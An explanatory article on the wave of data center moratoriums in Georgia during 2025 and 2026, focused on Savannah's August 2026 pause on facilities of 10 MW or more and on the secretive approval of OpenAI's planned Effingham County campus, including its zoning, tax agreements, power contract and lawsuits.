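# Savannah's Data Center Moratorium and Other Local Restrictions in Coastal Georgia, 2026

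## Data centers, zoning and temporary development bans in Georgia

During 2025 and 2026, dozens of city and county governments in the US state of Georgia adopted moratoriums on data centers, the buildings full of computers behind cloud storage, streaming and artificial intelligence. A moratorium temporarily stops a government from accepting, processing or approving applications for one kind of development, usually so that officials can write rules for it first. Savannah, the largest city on Georgia's coast, adopted one on 27 August 2026, five weeks after the AI company OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center in neighboring Effingham County. Several nearby governments had imposed moratoriums before Savannah did.

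### What makes a data center large

A data center is a facility used mainly to house computers that store, process or distribute data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Some serve a single company, while others, known as colocation centers, rent space to many customers who install their own machines. The biggest are hyperscale campuses, used by firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can cover hundreds of acres.

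Developers and planners state a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because floor area is a poor guide to how much power and cooling it needs. Densely packed AI equipment may need much more of both per square foot than conventional equipment, according to Drawdown Georgia's *Data Centers in Georgia*. In *Data Center Development from a Water Perspective*, slides by two Atlanta-area water planners, Johnson and Benoit (2026) estimate that one megawatt can supply 650 homes. Savannah's moratorium covers new construction starting at 10 MW, which would supply about 6,500 homes. Johnson and Benoit call even a 50 MW data center small and note that some proposals now exceed 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

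A data center's size in megawatts can refer to its power capacity or its IT capacity, and the difference matters near a legal threshold. Cleanview's online tracker, *Data centers in Georgia* (2026), defines power capacity as what a campus is built to draw from the grid and IT capacity as the part that reaches the servers. Cooling takes roughly 30% of the power, so a center with 7 MW of computers could easily draw 10 MW.

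Cooling also accounts for most of the water data centers use. Evaporative systems consume a great deal, and Johnson and Benoit report requests in metro Atlanta for as much as 9 million gallons a day, enough for 90,000 people by their rule of thumb of 100 gallons per person. A closed-loop system reuses the same fluid and typically needs 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, but it costs more to install and uses more electricity. The two planners see developers shifting to closed loops and say that most proposals don't ask for the volumes people first feared. Water is still a common reason for moratoriums, and a reasonable one, since a developer may choose evaporative cooling wherever local rules allow it.

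### Who decides what

Zoning divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to cities and counties, and the state's Zoning Procedures Law requires them to give public notice and hold hearings when they use it. A city council makes zoning decisions inside the city limits, and a county commission makes them for unincorporated land, which is outside any city.

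Georgia counties and cities cannot impose moratoriums on each other's territory. Cobb County, northwest of Atlanta, halted new permit applications in February 2026 only in its unincorporated area, according to *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. Marietta, a city inside Cobb, has extended its own moratorium to the end of 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). Annexation can also change which government's zoning applies. Monroe County, in central Georgia, adopted a moratorium in December 2025 after a backlash against very large proposals, including the Forsyth Technology Campus. The City of Forsyth has annexed that project's site, so the county's zoning doesn't apply there.

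Companies often deal first with an industrial development authority (IDA), a public body separate from the elected county commission. An IDA recruits companies and can own land and grant tax relief. It has no vote on zoning, but if the land it offers is already zoned for the project, the commission may have little left to decide.

Projects above a certain size also go through a state-required Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review. The local government considering the project must send it to one of Georgia's 12 regional commissions, which assesses its likely effects on water, power and traffic. The host government then makes the final decision, according to the Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Synopsis of Rules Regarding the Developments of Regional Impact Process*. A department official told its board that this is "entirely a local decision," according to Now Georgia's *Georgia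 board approves new review process for large data centers*.

The review is useful mainly for publicizing proposed projects, but it did not do that for new data centers during part of 2025. Metro Atlanta governments had submitted six data centers for review from 2020 to 2022, then 44 from the start of 2023 to May 2025. Some regional commissions processed them as industrial and others as commercial, according to The Current GA's *Georgia board approves new review process for large data centers* (2025). In June 2025 the department stopped admitting data centers to the process while it wrote a category for them. Cities and counties could still approve projects, but the public had no central place to see what developers were proposing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers to get regional review, public notice on key Georgia website* (2025). The board adopted the new category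 on 20 November 2025.

The Compute Law Blog, an unsigned site that cites the state rules, puts the threshold for regional review outside metro Atlanta at 500,000 square feet or 200 acres. If that is right, a developer could turn a 200,000-square-foot warehouse into a data center (a "conversion", as Savannah's ordinance calls it) without regional review.

A city council in Georgia can refuse a data center a site, but it can't set the price of the center's power or stop the utility from building plants to supply it. The Georgia Public Service Commission, an elected state body, regulates the state's main utility, Georgia Power, including its rates and its plans for new power plants. Accordingly, the draft ordinance that the City of Savannah placed on its council agenda disclaims any attempt to regulate the generation, transmission or distribution of power. *Georgia's Data Center Boom* (Shockey,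 2025) notes that the commission requires data centers to pay the cost of their energy use. In December 2025 the commission approved 9,885 MW of new generation, about 80% of it for AI data centers, according to the Compute Law Blog.

### By right, special use and vested rights

A local government's control over a project depends on how its code classifies the use. When a use is allowed by right, a developer whose plans meet the written standards gets the permits without a discretionary vote by any elected body. A special use, which some codes call a conditional use, needs case-by-case review and approval. *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that Effingham County allows data centers by right on land zoned for heavy industry. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, suggested in August 2026 that his city might make them a special use, which would send each proposal to the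 planning commission and the council.

New rules don't necessarily apply to projects already under way. A developer can acquire a vested right to finish under the old rules, usually by obtaining a permit or an official assurance and spending money in reliance on it. LaGrange, a city near the Alabama line, excluded an existing data center project from its 2025 moratorium. If a government waits for a controversial proposal before reviewing its code, the new rules may therefore not apply to that proposal.

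That risk is greatest where the code doesn't mention data centers. Staff then have to fit an application into an older category, such as warehousing or light industry, which may be allowed by right. Covington, east of Atlanta, adopted a moratorium in January 2026 partly out of concern that its industrial zones treated data centers this way. Bulloch County listed data centers as neither a permitted nor a conditional use, and commissioners wanted time to decide whether to prohibit or regulate them. In an October 2025 story carried by GPB, the state's public broadcaster, Lamar County's planning director said, "Our code does not currently have the term 'data center' in it." The county had learned that July that Amazon Web Services had bought a 985-acre site there.

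Some local governments have written data center rules without pausing applications. Bartow County, northwest of Atlanta, finished an ordinance in January 2025 that requires a 200-foot buffer and limits noise to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. Its administrator told a reporter that he would gladly take projects other counties turned down. The case for a moratorium is that drafting rules takes months and happens in public, which gives developers time and reason to apply under the old code.

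### From adoption to expiry

A local government starts a moratorium by voting on a resolution or an ordinance. Some governments first pass a short emergency version and hold the full hearing afterwards. Newton County, home to a large Meta data center, adopted a halt of about a month in February 2026 and then extended it in steps to 7 October.

Once the moratorium takes effect, staff turn away new applications. Under Savannah's draft, applications already on file are put on hold but keep their filing dates. Meanwhile, the city studies its water, sewer, power and road capacity and works out how to zone data centers. The moratorium expires after a set number of days unless the council votes to extend it. A Georgia court may or may not uphold a given moratorium, but procedural errors alone can undo local rules. Jones County had to rescind its September 2025 zoning amendments because of defects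 in its public notice.

Moratorium lengths vary a lot. Polk County chose 60 days, Thomas County 12 months, and Decatur County set no end date. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part, which is longer than Savannah's 155 days. Moratoriums often last past their first deadline. DeKalb County set a 100-day moratorium in June 2025 and extended it repeatedly. Dukes (2026), in *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*, reports a further extension to September 2026, for a total of about fifteen months.

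A moratorium is a poor predictor of whether a local government will later ban data centers or allow them. *Georgia Moratoria* lists 24 moratoria up to April 2026, ten of which had already ended. Fayetteville replaced its 90-day moratorium with a ban on new data centers in every zoning district. Athens-Clarke County now allows them in heavy industrial zones with tighter review and closed-loop cooling. Coweta County's moratorium expired on 3 November 2025, six weeks before the county adopted its permanent ordinance. In April 2026, commissioners there voted 3–2 to rezone 829 acres for a data center project of about 900 MW.

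### The spread across Georgia

In the first half of 2026, the Atlanta area had more data center capacity, measured by electricity, under construction than anywhere else in the country, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE cited in *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (Hansen, 2026). It was the first time any market had passed Northern Virginia.

Counts of Georgia's data centers vary with what they include, and the largest consist mostly of unfinished projects. Van Brimmer gives about 160 active and planned data centers, a figure from the marketing firm Datacenters.com. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* lists 235 as of February 2026, with 94 operating and 141 planned. Its "planned" category includes sites under construction and land that developers are holding. Cleanview listed 249 in November 2026, of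 which 49 were operating. It counts only whole buildings, whereas some directories count separate rooms in one building as separate data centers. Counted by campus, Cleanview's total falls to 98, with 16 operating. *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat* (Schrock, Benatar and colleagues, 2026) probably also counted by campus, since it gives approximately 17 operating data centers statewide.

Local restrictions have increased along with data center proposals. GPB's October 2025 story counted eight cities and counties that had passed moratoriums since March. By late August 2026, Savannah was joining about 40 others, The Current GA reported in a story it shared with GPB. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) gives a matching count from a tracker at Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center, with almost 40 local governments that "have approved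 some form of moratorium." This is a running total of cities and counties, and not all of the moratoriums were still in force by then, since some had expired or been replaced by permanent rules. Permanent rules were spreading about as fast. A June 2026 map by Kala Hunter shows 20 counties and 15 cities that had added data center language to their codes since 2024, and another 18 governments that were drafting it.

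The state legislature considered two statewide moratoriums. *House Bill 1012* (Romman, Ridley and colleagues, 2026) would have barred every city, county and local authority from issuing permits for data center construction until 1 March 2027. *House Bill 1059* (Jackson, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) would have imposed a longer halt, from July 2026 to the end of 2028, and created a 14-member commission to study the industry's effects. The commission's report, with its recommendations for a statewide or model zoning ordinance, was not due until October 2029, nine months after the halt would have ended. Both bills exempted permits issued before July 2026. Neither set a minimum size, so both would have covered facilities far below Savannah's 10 MW threshold.

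Ruwa Romman, the lead sponsor of House Bill 1012 and then a candidate for governor, told The Atlanta Voice that the bill was meant to give officials time to regulate "before we permanently alter the landscape of our state." The Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Neither bill became law before the session ended, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*, and lawmakers passed no other limits on data centers. Calls for a statewide halt have continued from the Sierra Club (2026) and US Senator Raphael Warnock. For now, each city and county sets its own rules, so a developer who faces a moratorium in one can apply in another.

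### The coastal counties

Local jurisdictions on the Georgia coast are generally close together. Savannah is the seat of Chatham County, at the northern end of the coast. Garden City, Bloomingdale and Port Wentworth are separate cities in the same county, each with its own zoning, and the county government zones the unincorporated land between them. Effingham County borders Chatham on the inland side, and the OpenAI site there is about a 30-minute drive from downtown Savannah. Bulloch County, whose seat is Statesboro, is farther inland.

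Interstate 95 runs south from Savannah through Bryan and Liberty counties to Glynn County, which includes Brunswick, and then to Camden County on the Florida line. Jesup, a small city inland from Glynn, is about 90 minutes from Savannah. By late October 2026, data center developers were making inquiries in cities across Bulloch, Bryan, Effingham and Liberty counties, including some cities that had never received an inquiry before, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave* (2026).

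## OpenAI's planned data center in Effingham County

Project Camellia, OpenAI's planned campus, would occupy about 1,400 acres near the small city of Rincon in Effingham County, which has 75,000 people. The site is part of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, a 2,600-acre industrial park about 12 miles from Savannah's port, according to WABE's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County*. OpenAI plans to spend $20 billion on four buildings with more than 4 million square feet of floor space. Georgia Power would supply 3.2 GW of electricity, in phases between 2028 and 2032. That is enough for 2.3 million homes. It is 320 times the threshold for Savannah's moratorium and about a third of the new generation that the Public Service Commission approved in December 2025.

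### Nine months of private talks

Georgia Power brought OpenAI to the county. The Current, after reviewing more than 150 pages of records, reported in August 2026 that the utility had been giving Georgia counties information about data centers since at least February 2025. In October 2025 a Georgia Power representative presented hypothetical revenue figures at the Effingham commissioners' annual retreat. On 30 October the utility arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority.

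OpenAI then negotiated three agreements in parallel, and the project needed all of them. They covered electricity with Georgia Power, tax terms with the authority, and land with a private company, Broe Real Estate. Broe was involved because the authority, which had bought the land in 2006 for about $31 million, made Broe and its partner OmniTRAX the exclusive agent and master developer for the whole park in a 7–1 board vote in 2016, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. The 75-year agreement lets Broe market the land, negotiate, and sign contracts on the authority's behalf. Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, says he inherited the agreement.

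County Manager Tim Callanan joined the talks in January 2026, and the school superintendent heard about them in February. In public, officials kept saying they weren't seeking a data center. At a town hall in Rincon on 21 April, Herndon reportedly said the authority was not actively considering a data center project. He had been talking to OpenAI several times a week since the start of the year. Four days before the town hall, the authority had signed an agreement with an Alabama public relations firm whose job included "issue management," according to The Current's *Effingham agency pays tens of thousands to plug OpenAI project* (2026). Herndon says the firm also works on the authority's other projects.

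That spring a group of local officials toured OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Commissioner Roger Burdette said the visit turned him from a skeptic into a supporter. Accounts differ on who paid for the trip. In July, Burdette told constituents that OpenAI had paid, according to The Current's *2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner* (2026). In August a person familiar with the trip told The Current that officials had bought their own plane tickets and the authority had covered the hotels. The outlet asked for the expense records but had not received them when it published.

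The authority's board approved the deal unanimously on Tuesday, 21 July 2026. OpenAI had picked the date, two days ahead of the board's usual schedule. The authority emailed a notice to seven people three business days beforehand and posted one on its building, but put nothing on its website. The agenda listed the item under the codename "Project Gateway." Three people from OpenAI attended the meeting, with nobody there from the general public.

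OpenAI and the county announced the project the next day. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them angry, came to an open house on 23 July, according to The Current's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026). "It's a done deal," Aaron McLear, an OpenAI vice president, told The Current at the event.

### Why the project needed no rezoning

The county commission never voted on whether to allow the data center, because its zoning code already permitted data centers at the site. The industrial park has been zoned industrial since 2006. In January 2025 the commissioners unanimously adopted a table of permitted uses that listed data centers in light industrial districts, and in April they extended the table to heavy industrial districts. That allowed data centers in the park by right six months before OpenAI first met the authority. Callanan told the Effingham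 Herald that the county had taken a fairly standard list of uses and that nobody had asked for data centers to be on it. He said the county would probably have treated a data center as heavy industry even without the listing.

McLear said OpenAI chose the site partly for its existing zoning and available utility infrastructure. Developers had already built about 6 million square feet of warehouses in the park with no county approval beyond site plan review. Callanan presents the data center as a substitute for another 8 million square feet of warehouses, and Burdette told residents he would rather have 400 jobs than 1,000 more trucks. The comparison is fair for traffic but not for electricity, since no warehouse needs close to 3.2 GW. A table of permitted uses with no size limit allows Project Camellia on the same terms as a small server building.

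The commissioners kept some influence. They nominate the authority's board members, as Burdette conceded when a constituent pressed him, and the site plan, which covers matters such as buffers and setbacks, needs their approval. They have since postponed their vote on that plan and a moratorium of their own.

### Who signed nondisclosure agreements

Van Brimmer reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that OpenAI "required local government officials to sign nondisclosure agreements" during the negotiations. The newspaper's longer account, *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026), also says the company insisted on agreements from Effingham officials while it was comparing locations. "Officials" could mean the elected commissioners, the county's staff or the separate development authority.

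Herndon confirmed to the Effingham Herald that the development authority had signed such an agreement, and said about 75% of the companies it works with ask for one while choosing a site. Records obtained by The Current show that OpenAI released him from his obligations on 13 July, eight days before the vote.

Burdette and other commissioners who knew about the talks were not under nondisclosure agreements, and neither was the school superintendent, Yancy Ford, according to the same reporting. The commissioners therefore chose to stay silent. Burdette has said this was because the county had nothing in writing until the last minute and nobody wanted to scare OpenAI away.

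A lawsuit filed in September alleges that Callanan, the county's top appointed official, signed an agreement with OpenAI OpCo LLC that kept him from telling the public about the project, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation. If it is true, the agreement restricted him but not the elected officials he worked for.

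### Electricity rates and the power contract

OpenAI published a set of commitments on the day of the announcement, in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). The first is that the project will not raise residents' electricity rates. OpenAI says it will pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service it needs, and will cut its power use when demand is high, before residential customers are affected.

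Many people at the open house expected their bills to rise anyway. Others object to the pollution from new power plants, which OpenAI's commitments don't address. Georgia Power is seeking state permits to expand two gas plants, including Plant McIntosh in Effingham County.

The promise on rates has firmer legal backing than most of the others, because OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power covers the cost of serving the site. The two companies sent a draft of about 100 pages to the Public Service Commission on 15 July. The commission's staff prepared objections, and Georgia Power won more time to negotiate. At a hearing on 13 August, Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, pushed for more transparency, and the commission extended its review to 26 August. It approved the contract late that month, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*. The Current reports that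 the commission can review such a contract but can't veto it, so the approval may be a weaker check than it sounds.

Georgia Power redacted the entire contract as a trade secret, so residents cannot compare it with OpenAI's promise. The utility says it never shares customers' information. Hubbard, who has read the contract, said he looked at whether OpenAI is posting enough collateral to cover the utility's costs if the project ends early, and whether its minimum monthly payments cover the cost of service. He said the final version had better language against shifting costs to households and small businesses, but that a future commission would have to be willing to enforce it. He still thought a contract 32 times the size of the "large-load" threshold had received too little scrutiny.

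Hubbard praised one term, which lets Georgia Power, at its own discretion, cut the power it delivers to the campus by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is under stress. No Georgia Power customer had agreed to that before. The term could reduce the number of plants the utility has to build, and it makes OpenAI's general pledge about high demand a contractual obligation.

### Water, noise and the regional review

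OpenAI says the campus will use a closed-loop cooling system and that its ongoing water needs will be like those of an office building with the same number of employees. But Lee (2026) writes in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* that the center will require millions of gallons to operate. These claims could both be true, since a data center with a typical closed-loop system uses about 2 million to 18 million gallons a year, and Project Camellia is far larger than a typical data center.

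Noise isn't among the written commitments. Local officials have mostly responded to concerns about it by describing their trip to Abilene. Callanan said people there could talk without shouting, and Burdette found the data center quieter than a machine shop. Those impressions don't settle the residents' concern, which includes low-frequency sound reaching nearby homes and an elementary school. At a county workshop on 29 August, Callanan described how OpenAI intends to limit noise, according to The Current's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026). About 70 people attended, nearly all opposed to the project. They also raised the risk of fire in the large batteries used for backup power and asked for contractual obligations in place of promises. Commissioner Beth Helmly agreed that "we do need to get everything in writing."

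The state-required regional review might have supplied some of the missing facts before the deal, but it began after the authority's vote. A county planner filed the first form hours after the announcement and left blank the sections on water use, energy supply and environmental effects, The Current reported. Officials in Troup and Clayton counties filed forms for other data centers the same week, with estimates of water demand and traffic. Callanan said Effingham would fill in the answers after it had the state's feedback.

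The Coastal Regional Commission released its final report on 26 August. It raised concerns about wetlands, floodplains, stormwater, wildlife and water quality, and advised the county to evaluate flood risk and the effect on drainage. Buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces would cover about 65% of the site, or roughly 900 acres. The environmental group Savannah Riverkeeper said this could substantially increase runoff and carry pollutants into nearby waterways. The county could not approve a preliminary site plan until the commission released the report.

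### Community money and the tax agreements

OpenAI has also promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project and said that an independent firm will publicly audit its commitments each year. A person familiar with the talks told The Current that the company had first offered $20 million and raised the figure shortly before the vote. Neither sum is in the agreement the authority signed. OpenAI has since given $2 million for Atlas Park, a county park, according to a headline in the Effingham Herald.

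OpenAI has said it will write its commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact" after hearing from residents. The pledges on water, community money and audits depend on the company's goodwill unless the compact is enforceable or the county makes them conditions of its approval.

The authority's agreement with Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate, commits the company to investing $4 billion and creating 80 jobs in each of five construction phases from 2028 to 2034, for a total of $20 billion and 400 jobs. County leaders, however, have spoken of up to 1,000 permanent jobs, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*.

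Under the same agreement, OpenAI will make annual payments for 15 years in place of property tax on its buildings and equipment, calculated at a 50% discount. Herndon expects the payments to total about $870 million. Because they are not taxes, the campus stays off the county's official list of taxable property. Georgia gives extra money to school districts whose tax base is small for their number of students, and adding $20 billion to the list could have cost Effingham's district that grant.

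The original formula used the county's 2026 tax rates, which became a problem when local governments decided to lower those rates. A cut for homeowners in 2026 would also have reduced OpenAI's payments for the next 15 years. On 31 August the authority's board fixed the company's rate at 32 mills, as the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reported. (A mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value.)

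In two other votes that day, the board gave up its own two-mill tax for 2026 and agreed to transfer up to $90 million to the county and the school district over three years, starting with $21 million for the county and $9 million for the schools. The money is for roads, water and sewer work and other economic development, and the school district planned to use its share to help lower its tax rate from 18.45 to 16.45 mills. Several residents tried to speak, but the board took no public comment at special called meetings.

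According to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, the county estimates that the project will eventually cut the average homeowner's property tax by 40%. The August agreements gave the county and the schools a financial stake in the project before the commissioners voted on its site plan.

### The lawsuits

Opponents have filed three lawsuits, and the development authority is a defendant in two of them. The first, filed on 2 September in Effingham County Superior Court, names only the county. Three residents argue that the commissioners gave final approval to a zoning ordinance on 4 August without the two public hearings that the county's rules require. The ordinance allows data centers on industrial land. The plaintiffs ask the court to throw it out but not to stop Project Camellia.

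The timing complicates their case. The complaint alleges that the ordinance "paved the way" for the data center, but the commissioners passed it two weeks after the announcement, and the county says its code had allowed data centers since 2025. If the 2025 table would still apply without the new ordinance, the plaintiffs could win without changing the site's zoning. Lee describes their claim more broadly, as an objection to the county listing data centers in the table at all without a hearing, and a ruling on that ground could matter more.

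Residents and environmental advocates brought the second suit, as Krugman reported in *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). They sued the authority on 21 September, alleging violations of Georgia's open-government laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). This suit threatens the project more directly than the first because the plaintiffs are asking the judge to void key parts of the deal, as Lee reported in *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center* (2026). In late October they asked for a ruling without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). No ruling has been reported.

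Georgia's Open Meetings Act requires an agency to post notice of its meetings on its website. The Current found that the authority hadn't done so for its 21 July meeting, which could weaken the authority's defense. Herndon says all the board's meetings are open, as state law requires.

In the third suit, filed on 6 November in Effingham State Court, three residents accuse OpenAI, the authority, county officials and others of conspiring to keep the project secret until the land was committed. They allege fraud and civil racketeering and want financial damages, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026). Their law firm also filed the zoning case. WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026) calls this the second suit against OpenAI, but the September zoning case named only the county.

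### Reaction outside the county

US Senator Raphael Warnock visited the site, met residents and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction, though as a federal senator he has no vote on one. Under his proposal, Georgia could exempt a project that met five conditions, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. Project Camellia would fail at least one of them, a ban on nondisclosure agreements.

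Nearby local governments could act. At the July open house, a resident asked Burdette whether he saw any red flags, given that people in Bulloch County and Port Wentworth were pushing for moratoriums. Burdette answered that those places didn't know what was best for Effingham. Officials elsewhere on the coast had reason to check whether their codes also allowed data centers by right. Van Brimmer reported that governments across the region took up more data center restrictions in the weeks after the announcement, and that Savannah wanted to avoid a similar controversy.

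## Savannah's vote of 27 August 2026

When Savannah's council voted, nobody had applied to build a large data center in the city. The zoning code had no category for one and no noise, water use or setback standards specific to data centers. In Effingham County, OpenAI had just secured its site without the elected commissioners voting on whether to allow a data center there. Savannah's leaders wanted their own rules in place before a developer applied.

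### The mayor's first proposal

Mayor Van Johnson raised the subject on 1 August 2026, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, in a conversation at the state Democratic convention in Savannah. Van Brimmer reported that Johnson said the city needed to strengthen its zoning ordinance and that one solution might be to make data centers a special use. That change to the code would have been permanent, and the moratorium came later to give the city time to make it.

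Data centers had been one of the most popular topics at the convention. Peter Hubbard, the public service commissioner who later pressed for more openness about OpenAI's power contract, was running for re-election. When he asked the roughly 1,000 people in the ballroom who was concerned about "unchecked data center growth", nearly all raised a hand, The Current GA (2026) reported in its newsletter of 4 August. The Current also noted risks for Democrats, because unions tend to welcome the construction jobs and AI companies may spend heavily against candidates who attack the industry. But opponents of the Effingham project included as many Republicans as Democrats, so a pause was probably a fairly safe position for a Savannah mayor.

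The council's next regular meeting, on 13 August, had no data center item, but members argued at length about special uses because a restaurant on East 41st Street wanted to serve alcohol. The code allowed the restaurant by right, but alcohol sales needed a special use permit, with a $2,300 fee that the city keeps even if it refuses the permit. According to the minutes (City of Savannah, *City Council Regular Meeting*, 2026), Johnson said special uses let the council review things that need extra public scrutiny. The council approved the permit 7–2.

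A data center would presumably go through the same process as that restaurant, and several council members were unhappy with the process. The Chatham County-Savannah Metropolitan Planning Commission makes a recommendation before the council hears a special use request. The city and the county both appoint its members. Alderman Nick Palumbo said he didn't know why county appointees weighed in on city decisions, and he wanted to "gut the entire thing." Alderwoman Alicia Miller Blakely defended the commission as the body with the professional planners. Johnson objected that the council had received two recommendations on the restaurant, one from the commission and one from its staff.

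Making data centers a special use would still give elected officials a vote on each proposal, which Effingham's commissioners did not have. But without written standards on noise, water and location, the council would have to settle those questions again for every project, and developers would have little idea beforehand what the city would accept.

Pressure for a moratorium grew after 12 August, when officials in Jesup unveiled a feasibility study for a data center there. By 25 August, Savannah had scheduled its own vote for 27 August.

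### The hearing and the vote

The council met at City Hall at 2 p.m. on Thursday 27 August with 61 items on its agenda. The City of Savannah's *City Council Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists both the public hearing on the moratorium and its adoption for that day, although Direct Message News' *Savannah, Georgia just froze new data-center development at 10 megawatts or more* (2026) dates the vote to 28 August.

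The moratorium's hearing was item 17 on the agenda and the vote was item 27. The agenda placed it among ordinances up for first and second reading together, which let the council introduce and adopt it in one afternoon. Members had been more cautious with two ordinary zoning amendments on 13 August, when they stopped at the first reading. Johnson asked for a workshop on those amendments, and Alderwoman Carolyn Bell suggested consulting developers, builders and engineers. Speed makes more sense for a moratorium, because developers can keep applying under the old code until it passes, but it gives residents and landowners less time to read the text.

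City staff recommended approval. In their summary, the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), they promised a comprehensive study during the 155 days and noted that the council could extend the moratorium if needed. They put the financial impact at $0, which evidently excludes staff time for the study. Bridget Lidy, the city's director of planning and urban design, was the contact for both items.

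The city accepted public comments only during hearings, so item 17 was the residents' chance to speak. Speakers were asked to keep to two minutes. The Savannahian's *Data center moratorium headlines marathon meeting* led its account of the long session with the moratorium. The news reports quote the mayor but no residents, so it is unclear who spoke at the hearing and whether anyone asked for a longer pause, a ban or no moratorium at all.

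Johnson's argument was mainly about timing. He said the city had to "set the rules for Savannah before the market sets it for us." The Current GA (2026) reported in its newsletter of 1 September that he wanted to know how data centers would affect the electrical grid, water, infrastructure, land use, neighborhoods and taxpayers, and whether the economic benefits were worth the long-term effects. The council can study all of these, but it has direct authority over only some, such as land use and the city's own water system.

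The Current GA reported that the vote was unanimous but gave no tally. The council has nine voting members, including the mayor. Savannah's minutes of 13 August describe several 8–1 votes as having passed "unanimously", so the word may not rule out a dissenting vote, but no report mentions anyone voting against the moratorium.

### Empty warehouses and closed plants

Savannah has plenty of existing industrial property that a data center developer could use, though it has no 2,600-acre industrial park like the one on offer to OpenAI in Effingham. Van Brimmer reports several million square feet of vacant warehouse space in the city and several shuttered industrial sites. International Paper closed its Savannah mill in 2025, and the 735-acre riverfront property was for sale in July 2026. The SeaPoint Industrial Terminal occupies 226 acres where a chemical plant once stood.

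Together the mill and SeaPoint cover about 960 acres, roughly two-thirds the area of OpenAI's site. Either one could hold a very large data center, and former industrial land may offer the same zoning and utility connections that drew OpenAI to Effingham.

The city's main concern about warehouses, set out in the preamble to the moratorium ordinance, was that converting large industrial buildings could displace the businesses its industrial districts were planned for and make it harder to attract and keep a range of employers. Project Camellia gives a rough idea of how many jobs a converted warehouse might provide. OpenAI has committed to 400 jobs there in more than 4 million square feet, or about one for every 10,000 square feet. At that rate, a 200,000-square-foot warehouse would employ about 20 people, though smaller data centers may be staffed differently.

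This argument is weaker for a building that has long been empty, since a vacant warehouse employs nobody and its owner may reasonably prefer a data center to no tenant. The city holds that a data center would strain infrastructure and conflict with neighboring uses just as much in a building that had been empty. It also worried that if the moratorium protected only occupied warehouses, an owner could get around it by letting a lease run out before applying.

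The preamble also lists reasons old industrial buildings may not suit data centers. A warehouse built to hold pallets may need a stronger structure, a bigger electrical connection and a better fire suppression system before it can hold thousands of servers. Its cooling equipment and backup generators may be close to neighboring businesses. The zoning code had no standards for these issues.

### How much interest had developers shown?

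City bodies have given three accounts of developer interest, and they don't quite match.

Before the vote, Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority said large-scale data center developers had not yet shown interest in the city, though smaller operators had explored putting server farms in empty buildings within the city limits. After the vote, the city's press office said a larger data center had already approached Savannah, according to Magtoto's GPB report *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (2026). In the ordinance, the city cites increased interest from developers in converting buildings of 200,000 square feet or more.

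These accounts may all be accurate. A developer could have contacted City Hall without going through the economic development authority, or approached the city after Tollison spoke. "Larger" is also vague, since the press office gave no company, site or power capacity. A project can be larger than a small server room and still be well short of what Tollison would call large-scale. The conversions mentioned in the ordinance could be the same inquiries that Tollison described, since a modest operator might want part of a huge warehouse.

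The ordinance is the least reliable of the three as evidence of demand. City attorneys write a preamble partly to justify the ordinance if someone sues, and this one cites no specific inquiries or numbers. The safest conclusion is that Savannah had received some early interest, mostly in existing buildings, and no formal application for a large data center. City officials told GPB that they wanted time to work out what they could permit before any such application arrived.

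Smaller projects were further along. The city had "accepted a permit" for a data center of less than 25,000 square feet, which could mean that it had approved the project or only received the application. Another small data center was pending. GPB didn't report where the two projects were, who was behind them or how much power they would use. The moratorium would not stop them if they stay below 10 MW and outside large industrial buildings. Most projects of that size would probably meet both conditions, though floor area alone doesn't guarantee it.

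### The case for the pause, and some reservations

The lack of rules is the best argument for Savannah's moratorium. The city had nothing in its code about low-frequency noise, generator emissions or water limits at data centers, and it had a lot of empty industrial space. No large application was on file, so a five-month pause would do developers little harm. Owners of vacant warehouses have more to lose, because they can't sell or lease them for conversion to data centers until it ends, but they can still seek other tenants.

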